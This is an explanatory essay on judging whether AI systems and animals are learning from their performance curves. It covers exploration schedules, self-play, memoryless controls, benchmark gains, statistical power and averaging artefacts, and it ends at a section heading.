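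Shuffling the whole sequence isn't always possible. Some sequences contain a deliberate change, such as a database whose tables get new names halfway through, and the two halves must stay in order. Shuffling tasks within each half is still possible, but it doesn't remove any difference in difficulty between the halves.

### Random exploration

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms explore during training by taking some actions at random. Since this usually costs reward, the score goes up when it stops.

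This could easily mislead someone reading a plot in the section *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. The plot compares four runs of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. For the first 100,000 steps, the agents chose the action with the highest estimate 80% of the time and explored the other 20%. For the next 100,000 steps, they didn't explore.

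The two levers that pay out on 80% and 20% of pulls show how large the effect can be. Imagine a player that has known for a long time which lever is better but still pulls a random lever on a fifth of trials. It earns

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$$

per trial on average. On the trial when exploration stops, its expected reward jumps to 0.80, although the player has learned nothing at that moment. In a longer game the jump may be bigger, because one random move can spoil many later ones.

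Training software often reduces exploration gradually. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the player's pulls are random, its expected reward is $0.80 - 0.30\,\varepsilon$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ steadily from 1 to 0 therefore raises the expected reward smoothly from 0.50 to 0.80, even if the player's estimates of the levers' payoffs never change.

The textbook plots the total reward so far, so a higher reward per step appears as a steeper line. It uses the slope after the algorithm has settled down to judge the final policy. This is sensible, but a comparison between that slope and the slope before step 100,000 would credit learning with the effect of the schedule. (The four runs also differed a great deal from one another, mainly because some agents never learned to visit a repair station.)

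To avoid the problem, the tester can pause training at regular intervals, switch off the added random actions, and test the policy before resuming. Any exploration or randomness that is part of the policy itself should stay. The frozen network of Wang and colleagues explored by pulling the informative lever first, and removing that behaviour would have meant testing a different policy. A rock-paper-scissors player likewise needs its own randomness to be unpredictable. The sampling temperature of a language model, a related setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words, should stay the same at every checkpoint.

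### Opponents that improve too

Programs for games such as chess often train by self-play, in which the opponent is a copy of the program itself. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a player with rating $R_A$ beats a player with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

if we ignore draws. Only the difference between the ratings matters. If the program and its twin both gain 100 points per training iteration, the difference stays at zero and the program keeps winning 50% of its games. A program that never changed would also win 50% against its twin, so the two curves would be identical.

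Playing the program against a frozen copy of its original version shows the improvement. The program wins 50% of games at the start, then 64%, 76%, 85% and 91% after successive iterations. After ten iterations it wins 99.7%, and this curve has also flattened, although the program is still improving at the same rate. The tester therefore needs several frozen versions from different stages of training.

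In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller tackled the same problem in simulations of two populations evolving in response to each other. They couldn't tell from scores against current opponents whether the populations were making progress, cycling through the same strategies or drifting at random. They proposed storing the best individuals of every generation and, at the end of the run, matching each one against the best opponents from every earlier generation.

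However, a system can beat its previous version every time without making overall progress. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) write in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the versions before that. This is false in rock-paper-scissors. A program that always plays rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time but ending up where it started.

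With only three moves, an observer would notice the cycle quickly. In a longer cycle it may take much longer. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a "disc game" in which each player is a point on a disc, and the result between players $v$ and $w$ is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

A positive number means $v$ wins. If both players are on the rim of a disc with radius 1, the result equals $\sin(\theta_w - \theta_v)$, where $\theta$ is each player's angle. So each player beats everyone up to half a turn ahead of it anticlockwise, and loses to everyone up to half a turn behind.

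Now suppose training moves a player 20 degrees clockwise at each iteration. For eight iterations, every new version beats all of its predecessors. The ninth draws with the original and the tenth loses to it. Every version's average score against opponents from all around the disc is exactly zero. An observer who stopped after eight iterations would have seen each new version beat all its frozen predecessors, although the program had changed a lot without becoming any stronger overall.

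Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that a finite set of opponents can't rule out a cycle, because a player that seems to lose to all the others may belong to one that nobody has fully observed. Adding opponents from separate training runs, or handwritten programs, makes it less likely that a cycle will go unnoticed. If the experimenter can choose the game, the simplest solution is to use only opponents that never change.

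### The memoryless copy and the gain

For an agent that carries notes or a long conversation from one task to the next, the natural control is a memoryless copy. This is the same system on the same tasks, with all earlier experience removed. On task $t$, the gain is the difference between the two scores:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}$$

The difficulty of the task affects both scores, so the subtraction removes much of it. Suppose the note-keeping assistant answers twenty questions a round, and the questions get harder:

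| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With notes | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Without notes | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Gain | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The assistant's scores fall by four, but its notes help it more in every round. The forgetful assistant is identical to its memoryless copy, so its gain over that copy would average zero however its scores changed.

A rising gain may not mean that the notes kept improving. They might have been complete after the first round and helped more later only because the questions got harder. In round 2 the notes recovered two of the eight answers that the copy missed (25%), and in round 5 they recovered six of fifteen (40%). The higher share suggests that the notes improved, but the harder questions may also be the kind that notes help with. To find out, the tester could try the final notes on new questions as easy as those in round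 2.

The copy must be memoryless, and how a tester ensures this depends on where the system keeps its experience. If the experience is in an external store, the tester can block writing, block reading or empty the store, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* explains. If it is in the weights, the tester needs a version from before the updates. Testers can easily overlook files, but an agent that has lost its conversation and can open last week's scripts still has memory.

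In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents work through sequences of machine-learning problems. The memoryless copy of each agent got a new session and an empty workspace for every task. Neither copy had any experience to use on the first task, so the copy with memory should have no advantage there except by chance, which makes that task a built-in check on the set-up. Qin and colleagues left the first task out of their averages. On their artificial problems, four of the five agents had a larger average advantage from memory on every later task than on the first.

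### Continual Learning Bench

In June 2026 Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench, which applies this comparison to language-model systems in six domains. They admit a task only if it meets three criteria:

- **Headroom:** Systems must start well below the highest possible score, so the thing to be learned can't be something that a model already knows from its training.
- **Shared latent structure:** The problems must have hidden regularities in common, such as an opponent's habits.
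- **Learning mechanism:** Earlier problems must provide information, such as error messages, that helps with later ones.

These criteria rule out tasks made by stringing together questions from existing tests, because solving one such question seldom helps with the next. They also make a lack of improvement more informative, because it is less likely to mean that the task had nothing to learn. Two of the researchers checked each task against the criteria, and two or three domain experts then judged whether it was realistic and whether a system with memory should improve at it.

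| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels exist, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | The layout of two software projects | Fixing a bug in few steps |
| Cohort Studies | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival in a fictional disease | Better survival estimates than a flat guess |
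| Database Exploration | 40 | Table names, units and date formats | Answering correctly after few queries |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | The habits of three opponents with fixed rules | Profit per hand |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | Growth rates of groups of products | Accurate five-year forecasts |

Most tasks change partway through. For instance, the database moves to new tables after question 20, and the poker opponents rotate, with earlier ones returning. Each system ran every task five times, except OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which mostly had one run because of cost. The researchers shuffled the problems within each stage where the task allowed it.

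Because the six tasks have different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{with}} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}$$

In the example with notes, the averages are 13 and 9.8 out of 20, so the normalised gain over the memoryless copy is $3.2 / 10.2$, or 31%. The benchmark also has a normalised reward for comparing how well different systems perform, which measures them all from the same starting point, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without memory.

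Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on both measures when it kept the full record of earlier problems in its context, with a reward of 22.3% and a gain of 25.4%. With a notepad instead of the full record, the same model had a reward of only 3.5% but a gain of 18.2%. The published totals for each task make it possible to work out where these gains come from:

| Normalised gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | Notepad |
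|---|---|---|
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| Codebase Adaptation | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| Cohort Studies | 6.9% | 16.5% |
| Database Exploration | 25.3% | 11.2% |
| Exploitable Poker | 2.8% | −24.5% |
| Sales Prediction | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% |

More than half of the difference in reward comes from Cohort Studies. There the notepad version had the lowest total of the twelve systems (−0.784) but the highest gain, because its memoryless copy did even worse (−1.579). So a system can have a high gain and still perform badly with or without its experience. The aggregate reward is also unstable. The leaderboard on Asawa and colleagues' website lists 19.6% for the full context and 13.2% for the notepad, a much smaller difference than in the paper, although the gains are almost the same.

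The learning was more uneven than the averages show. Nearly half of the full-context system's average gain comes from Sales Prediction, which has only 12 problems. The system's scores there rose by the third problem and stayed up, while the memoryless copy's scores kept fluctuating.

On Cohort Studies, Codebase Adaptation and Exploitable Poker, the curves with and without memory overlap. In poker the totals were 340 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) with memory and 317 without, a difference not much bigger than the standard error of 20. But in Codebase Adaptation the totals were 9.8 out of 19 with memory and 7.1 without, and the normalised gain was close to that in Blind Spectrum Monitoring, where Asawa and colleagues saw clear learning. Two jagged curves can cross repeatedly and still have different averages, so the gain is worth calculating even when the plot seems to show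 none.

Cohort Studies has a different weakness, which is that a flat gain may reflect the task as much as the systems. The experts considered its hidden structure learnable, but none of the twelve systems worked it out, and the agents get no scores between studies. The maximum score is calculated using the true survival model, so it doesn't show that anyone could find that model from the available data.

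In Database Exploration, a wrong answer, or one that takes more than 15 queries, scores zero. The memoryless copy often scored zero, while the system with memory usually avoided it. According to Asawa and colleagues, the gain on this task came from the copy's failures and not from improvement in the system with memory. The system's own performance curve would not have shown this gain.

They also separate the gain on the first problem of each new stage, where a system has only its older experience to rely on, from the gain on the remaining problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad gained the most on these first problems. GPT-5.4 with full context gained almost nothing on them, so it seems to have adapted within each stage and carried little over to the next.

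### Whether a gain is more than recall

In Blind Spectrum Monitoring, all twelve memoryless copies scored almost the same, about 19.76 out of 90. A copy that gets only the current radio scan can do little except report the signals in it. A system with memory can also report channels from earlier scans that have since gone silent, and it can do this without using its scores, just by following the rule "list every channel seen so far".

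So a gain shows that earlier experience helped, but it doesn't show that the feedback helped. A tester could check this by deleting the scores from the system's memory and leaving the earlier scans, much as Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's inputs.

Some researchers would deny that this kind of remembering is learning at all. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) compares agents' memories to filing cabinets, and argues that an agent with a well-organised one can get near-perfect results on recall tests without having learned anything. It recommends evaluating methods that change the model's weights. The gain partly answers this objection, because finding an old record counts only if it raises a later score. But nearly all the systems in Continual Learning Bench learn only through context and stored notes, so anyone who reserves "learning"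 for changes in the weights will reject the whole comparison.

A behavioural test can still show how far the experience carries over. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes repeating an earlier task, solving a new variant of it, and solving a different task with the same underlying structure. Recall is enough for the first, less useful for the second, and less useful still for the third. *MemTransfer* (2026) compared six forms of memory for an agent in a warehouse. Agents that succeeded often from the original starting point sometimes did much worse once conditions changed. A tester who had only repeated the original task would have overestimated what those agents had learned.

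### Other differences between the two copies

The system with memory also gets more text than its memoryless copy, and the extra text might change its behaviour whatever it contains. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested this by replacing coding agents' notes with a passage about dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat. Three models attempted 111 programming tasks four times each. Their success rates were 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 percentage points lower than with no notes, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The irrelevant text therefore didn't help, but it differed in length from the real notes, and a longer passage might have had a different effect.

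As a subtler control, Qin and colleagues gave some agents notes from other tasks. Relevant notes changed the agents' first solutions and how they searched for better ones, but didn't consistently improve the final results. To find out what made the memory useful, researchers can also compare the system with one that has its entire history in context, one that can look things up in a fixed reference source, and one that gets the same computing time.

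When a tester measures performance can matter as much as which control they choose. Qin and colleagues gave their agents 30 minutes per task. After a quarter of that time, the agents with experience led their memoryless copies by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. At the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. A tester who recorded only final scores would have found almost no gain, even though the agents with experience reached good solutions much sooner.

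Gains can also be negative. In the Mem0 experiment, the gain was 7.1 percentage points after 64 training conversations, −10.4 after 128 and −13.9 after 256. This dependence on the past rules out a memoryless policy but is not evidence that the system is learning, as with the player that switched after a win and stayed after a loss.

Huang and Ma looked for the cause in individual memory entries. They froze the memories of agents on three of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, removed one entry at a time and repeated the later problems five times with and without it. Between 12% and 33% of the entries lowered the later scores. A system with a gain near zero may therefore have stored plenty of both useful and harmful information, with effects that roughly cancel out.

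A memoryless copy also needs repeated runs, because its score can vary by chance. Asawa and colleagues ran it only once per task and system, reasoning that the order of the problems can't affect it. They give the same standard errors for the gains as for the rewards, which leaves out the uncertainty in that single run. Huang and Ma instead subtracted one shared reference for all systems with the same model, which they describe as the average of five memoryless runs. For GPT-5.4 with Mem0, both papers give the same poker result, a profit of 0.612 big blinds per hand. Asawa and colleagues subtract 0.753 and get a gain of −0.14, while Huang and Ma subtract 1.113 and get −0.50.

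## How much evidence a trend, or its absence, gives

The two poker gains for GPT-5.4 differ only because the memoryless runs they are measured against scored differently. Every point on a performance curve contains this kind of chance variation. To interpret a rise or a level stretch, an observer needs to know how much a fixed system's scores would vary by chance.

### Chance variation in a fixed system's scores

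Suppose a program with a fixed policy wins half its games in the long run, and a tester plays 12 games with each checkpoint. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from its long-run value. For games that end in a win or a loss, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{12}} \approx 0.144$$

where $p$ is the long-run win rate and $n$ is the number of games. A win rate over 12 games is therefore typically off by about 14 percentage points. The difference between two such win rates is off by about 20, since both contain errors. In 15% of comparisons, this unchanging program wins at least three more games at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one. Going from five wins to eight would look like a rise from 42% to 67%.

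With so few games, even the formula is unreliable. If the program wins all 12, the estimated standard error is zero, as though it could never lose. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which would be 76% to 100% after 12 wins in 12 games. In their simulations with 100 questions, error bars from the formula contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time.

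Many tests of language models are small enough for this to matter. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. On AIME'24, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, each right answer adds 3.3 points, and scores varied by up to 15 points. (They call this a standard deviation, but 30 independent questions can't produce one above about 9 points, so the 15 is more likely a range.) They also retested small models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. The improvements in models built on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell within the range of scores that version got without the extra training.

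In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a test whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

Asking the same questions repeatedly gives less evidence than asking the same number of different questions. Suppose an agent answers 30 questions ten times each and always gets the same ones right. Its 300 scores contain no more information than 30. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points instead of the correct 9.1. This is an extreme case, but *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, cites earlier work in which correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones.

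Underestimated standard errors make fixed systems seem to change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one recent analysis found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. With errors of that size, a test designed to raise a false alarm for 5% of fixed systems would raise one for 24% to 43% of them.

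The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model. Someone studying a performance curve could do the same by testing a single checkpoint ten times and plotting the results as if they came from ten checkpoints. If they make many such curves and the trend test detects a change in many more than 5% of them, the error bars are wrong.

### How many games a test needs

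By convention, a test at the 5% level reports a change when the difference between two scores exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To detect a real improvement 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. This gives the number of games needed at each checkpoint:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 games at each checkpoint. Some textbook versions of the formula give a slightly higher number, so 390 is a safe choice. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of games.

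With 12 games at each checkpoint, the test would detect the ten-point rise about 8% of the time, barely more often than it would report a change in a fixed system. An observer who cares only about rises can count only rises as positive results and keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. This reduces the number of games required to about 300 and raises the chance of detection with 12 games to about one in eight.

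A similar calculation applies when each measurement is a run through a whole set of tasks. If scores from single runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting an improvement of $\delta$ points takes about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each system. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 for a one-point improvement, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Published comparisons often use fewer runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts at the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Chance alone could therefore produce the differences of two or three points that are common between systems.

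Sample size also determines how much a flat result can rule out. Suppose the later checkpoint does one point better than the earlier one. With 390 games at each, the 95% interval for the true change runs from about −6 to +8 points, so a ten-point improvement is unlikely. With 12 games at each, it runs from about −39 to +41, which rules out hardly anything. The observer should decide before the test what size of improvement would matter, and report no such improvement only if the whole interval lies below it. Statisticians call a two-sided version of this an equivalence test.

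### Asking every checkpoint the same questions

The tester can often get more power without more questions. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance variation. One is that a model may answer the same question differently each time. The other is that the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and a different selection might have suited the model better or worse. If $A$ is the score on a question $x$ and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the answer, the variances add up:

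$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the answers.

Testers can average away the answer variation by asking each question many times. They can remove much of the question variation by giving both systems the same questions and comparing them question by question. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference has to be about 11 points to be significant if the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

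Another example compares two training runs from the same starting point on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One run scored higher throughout. With matched tasks, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance at the 5% level. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints increased the difference to 3.5 standard errors, but such averaging also blurs any sudden change within those checkpoints.

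A held-out test uses the same questions at every checkpoint, so the bumps in its curve come only from variation in the answers. Wang therefore objects to using those bumps as the only measure of uncertainty. Suppose a system whose answers involve no randomness goes from 50 right answers out of 100 to 52. Its policy has definitely changed, because a fixed policy would have given identical answers both times. But its score might easily have fallen on another 100 questions. An observer therefore has to account for variation between questions when judging whether the system improved in general, but not when judging only whether its policy is fixed.

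### Trends and jumps across many checkpoints

A tester with ten checkpoints can fit a straight line to the scores and check whether its slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Detecting a steady rise from 50% to 60% with 80% power takes about 190 games at each checkpoint. That is half as many per checkpoint as the two-checkpoint comparison needs, but the total is about 1,900 games instead of 780. The middle checkpoints add little information about the overall change, although they would show if the score rose and then fell.

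A simpler method uses only the order of the scores. If the system is fixed and conditions are constant, every order is equally likely, so three scores will be in ascending order one time in six, and five scores one time in 120. For longer curves, the tester can shuffle the scores many times and count how often the shuffled curve rises at least as steeply as the real one. If it rarely does, the real curve is evidence against a fixed policy, but not yet evidence of learning.

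A test that fits a straight line to the results can miss sudden learning, like that of the networks that mastered mazes between their first and second visits. Suppose a system jumps from 50% to 60% right after the first of ten checkpoints. To detect the jump, the straight-line test needs nearly four times as many games as a comparison of the first checkpoint with the other nine. If the jump comes halfway through, the test needs only about a third more games than a comparison of the two halves.

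Testers usually don't know in advance where a jump in the success rate will be, so they use a change-point test to search for it. One version looks for a bend in the running total of successes, which rises in a roughly straight line while the success rate is constant. With ten checkpoints, a jump could fall in any of nine places, which gives the search nine chances to find an apparent jump in random data. The tester can allow for this by shuffling the scores many times, running the same search each time, and counting how often it finds a jump at least as large as the original.

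### Repeating the training

All of these tests concern one trained system. They don't show whether its training method usually produces learning, because the same method can give different results when repeated. Training software makes random choices, such as the order of the data, and a seed determines them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually cover.

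*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports how much such results can vary between training seeds. AI coding agents tried to improve a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in five subjects, with three training seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was mostly one to three points, but it reached 5.6 for one result in mathematics and 6.9 for one in programming. By the formula above, detecting a two-point difference between training methods takes about 16 runs of each method if the standard deviation is 2 points, and more than 120 if it is 5.6.

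A few runs are enough when the difference is large. *MLToolBench* (2026) compared a training method called SPICE with a simpler one that rewarded only the final outcome, using three seeds for each. The simpler method's success rates on familiar kinds of task were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. SPICE did 20.8 points better on average, and each of its runs beat all three of the others. If the methods were equally good, SPICE's runs would take the top three places one time in twenty. The gap is also large compared with the spread of about one point between the simpler method's runs, which makes chance a much less likely explanation than the ranking alone does.

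Training a large model 20 times is usually too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found a partial substitute, which is to measure how much a test's score varies over the last few checkpoints of a single run. Tests with more variation between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs with different starting weights ($R^2 = 0.82$) or a different data order ($R^2 = 0.86$). Checkpoint variation can therefore help a developer choose a less noisy test. But it can't simply replace the error bar between runs, because the two kinds of variation can be strongly correlated without being equal in size.

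### Picking the best checkpoint afterwards

Developers often report the best checkpoint of a run. If ten checkpoints of a fixed policy that wins half its games in the long run each play 12 games, the best of the ten will win about 72% on average, or about 58% if each plays 100 games. It will seem to have improved on the first checkpoint by 22 or 8 points, but the improvement will disappear when developers retest it on new games.

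Choosing the best of several training runs after seeing the results has the same effect. The published learning curve for the networks trained on Harlow's task leaves out the less successful networks, so it doesn't describe how a typical network developed.

Two simple remedies are to evaluate the final checkpoint whatever its score, as *MLToolBench* did, or to choose a checkpoint with one set of tasks and test it with another. The choice between them can still affect the conclusion. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the original model scored 31.9% on science questions. After training by Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the final checkpoints averaged 30.1%, but the checkpoints that had done best on a stand-in test averaged 33.3%. An observer could report a fall or a rise depending on which checkpoints they used, and three seeds are too few to be confident of either.

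Comparing many systems creates the same problem as comparing many checkpoints. *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Smooth averages of sudden changes

Averaging over many learners reduces chance variation, but it can also change the shape of the curve. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, the psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average. He argued mathematically that if each learner's performance follows some function $f$ with its own parameters, the average of the individual curves generally differs from the curve for a learner with average parameters. Group curves can still help test a theory if the theorist works out what average curve the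 theory predicts.

Suppose that rats in an experiment either know that a tone signals food or do not, and that each rat which hasn't yet found out has a 5% chance of doing so on every trial. The proportion that know after $t$ trials is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,t}$$

This gives 40% after 10 trials, 64% after 20 and 87% after 40. The average rises smoothly with diminishing gains, although no rat improves gradually. A group of identical rats whose response grew a little on every trial could produce the same curve.

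In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued that this had misled researchers in several standard experiments. They examined individual records of pigeons pecking at a lit key before food arrived, rabbits and rats blinking in anticipation of a stimulus to the eye, rats checking a food hopper or running a maze, and mice finding a platform in a water tank. Many individuals jumped abruptly from their untrained level to nearly their final level. Gallistel and his colleagues suggested that an animal accumulates evidence about when food will come and starts responding once that evidence passes a threshold.

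Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this with 23 rats. Each rat heard or saw the same signal 20 times a day for 18 days, and a food pellet followed every time. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the 30-second signal and subtracted the count from the 30 seconds before it. To measure how abruptly each rat changed, Harris fitted a curve that can be gradual or step-like:

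$$R(t) = A\left(1 - e^{-(t/L)^{s}}\right)$$

$A$ is the final response level, $L$ sets how long the rise takes to appear, and $s$ sets its shape. With $s = 1$ the rat improves gradually from the first trial, and with a very large $s$ the curve is almost a step.

Harris left out one rat that nearly stopped responding. The other 22 took an average of 129 trials, or more than six days of training, to go from 10% to 90% of their final level of responding, with a range of 7 to 357 trials. A gradual learning rule with a threshold for responding fitted the records as well as the flexible curve did. However, each explained only about 30% of the variation from trial to trial, so the data couldn't strongly rule out other shapes.

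Harris also found that a change-point test can create the steps it is meant to detect. Harris used the test to locate each rat's largest jump, then lined up the records at that point and averaged them. The average showed a sharp step, but simulated rats that learned gradually, with random variation added, produced almost the same step. The test tends to pick out trials where a random low is next to a random high, so when the records are lined up at those trials, the random differences add up instead of averaging out.

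Even fixed systems can seem to jump in this way. For example, many programs might each have a fixed 50% chance of winning any game and play in blocks of 12. If an observer lines up their records at each program's first block with at least nine wins, the average win rate is 48% before that block, 78% in it and 50% afterwards. The return to 50% shows that the programs did not improve, but an observer who stopped each record at the first good block would never see it.

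Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, nevertheless recommend lining up animals' data at the point where each animal reaches a set standard, since training may have started long before an individual's behaviour changed. Requiring several good blocks in a row would reduce the problem. Moore and Kuchibhotla also warn that averaging within a session can hide fast changes in a single animal. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a conventional average over 20 subjects gave a smooth S-shaped curve that hid the effects of breaks between sessions.

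Individual people's learning curves are irregular too. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 of them, each with 500 measurements from one of four mental tasks. Several smooth pieces fitted the curves better than one smooth curve, even after a correction for the extra complexity. Performance usually dropped briefly where two pieces met and then rose above its earlier level, as one might expect when somebody switches to a better strategy. In a test that ended during the drop, the person would have seemed to be getting worse.

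Irregular curves don't rule out gradual learning. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, took a standard model in which associations grow gradually and let each response depend on the previous trial as well as the current one. The modified model fitted individual people's predictions better than the original. Some of the apparent jumps in these curves may therefore come from a gradual learner reacting to the previous trial.

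A group's average can improve even when most of its members follow fixed policies. If the average of 100 players rises from 50% to 60%, each player may have gained ten percentage points, or 20 may have gone from 50% to 100% while the other 80 stayed at 50%. An observer therefore can't tell from the average alone which players are learning.

Individual curves can settle this if there are enough trials. Software from MIT estimates a curve with error bounds for one subject and identifies a "learning trial", the first trial from which the subject is almost certainly performing better than chance for the rest of the experiment. The method works for tasks where a beginner can only guess. A system that already knew the answers would get a learning trial near the start without having learned anything.

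### When the weaker players leave

An average can also rise when no individual changes at all. Suppose 50 players always win 40% of their games and another 50 always win 60%. After each round, ten of the weaker players give up:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker players left | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Stronger players left | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
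| Average win rate | 50% | 51% | 53% | 54% | 57% | 60% |

The average rises by ten points even though every player follows a fixed policy. A larger sample would only make the rise look more certain. An average could rise the same way in a group of software agents if the less capable ones ran out of budget and stopped, or across training runs if a developer ended the weak ones early.

Dropout can hide learning as well. If players leave as soon as they become good, those who remain may have the same average score in every round even though everyone is improving.

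The observer can avoid both errors by comparing each player's score with that player's own earlier scores. In the example, every player's line is flat. Averaging only the players who stayed to the end also gives a flat line here, at 60%, but this method is less reliable in general because players who get lucky late may be more likely to stay.

### From a result to the probability of a learner

Power says how often a learner would produce a rise, but an observer who has seen a curve wants to know how likely it is that the system is a learner. Bayes' rule connects the two. If $L$ means that the system is a learner and $F$ that it is fixed, then

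$$P(L \mid \text{flat}) = \frac{P(\text{flat} \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(\text{flat} \mid L)\,P(L) + P(\text{flat} \mid F)\,P(F)}$$

Suppose learners and fixed systems were equally likely beforehand, and the test finds a rise in 80% of learners and 5% of fixed systems. Out of 100 of each, the test would find no rise in 20 learners and 95 fixed systems. So a system with no detected rise still has a $20/115$ chance, or 17%, of being a learner. If the test finds a rise, the chance is $80/85$, or 94%.

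These figures assume that every learner really improves on the test and that only chance makes fixed systems rise. Now suppose that half of all learners would show no real rise, perhaps because they had already reached the highest possible score. The test would then find a rise in 80% of one half and 5% of the other, or 42.5% of learners overall. Alternatively, confounds such as easier questions or players dropping out might make 30% of fixed systems rise. The results change considerably:

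| Situation | Chance of a learner after a flat result | Chance of a learner after a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of learners and 5% of fixed systems rise | 17% | 94% |
| Half of learners show no real rise | 38% | 89% |
| Confounds make 30% of fixed systems rise | 22% | 73% |
| Both problems together | 45% | 59% |
| Only 12 games at each checkpoint | 48% | 71% |

The last row uses the one-in-eight chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. A flat result from such a small test lowers the probability that the system is learning only from 50% to 48%, so it is very weak evidence of a fixed policy.

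The conclusion also depends on what the observer knew beforehand, so two observers can correctly draw different conclusions from the same flat curve. If the developer normally freezes both weights and memory, perhaps only one system in ten of this kind learns. In that case, a flat result from the good test in the first row leaves a 2% chance that the system is a learner, while a rise increases the chance to 64%. If nine in ten are learners, as might be true of models in the middle of training, a flat result from the same test still leaves a 65% chance.

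Repeating the test helps if learners give flat results only by chance. In the first row, a second, independent flat result would reduce the probability of a learner from 17% to 4%. Repeating the test helps much less if half of all learners would give a flat result every time. The probability then falls from 38% to 34%, and further flat results can't bring it below one third, because those learners give the same results as fixed systems.

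A rising score is also limited evidence of learning. Suppose learners and fixed systems are equally likely at the outset, and confounds make 30% of fixed systems rise. Even if a test detected every learner, a system with a rising score would still have a 23% chance of being fixed. Holding the difficulty constant or following each player separately can remove that doubt, but adding more games can't.

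## Reading a flat curve

A flat curve is weaker evidence of a fixed policy if many learners would also have produced one, as the calculations above showed. Often a learner would not have improved under the same conditions, or would have improved without raising its score.

### When no improvement suggests a fixed policy

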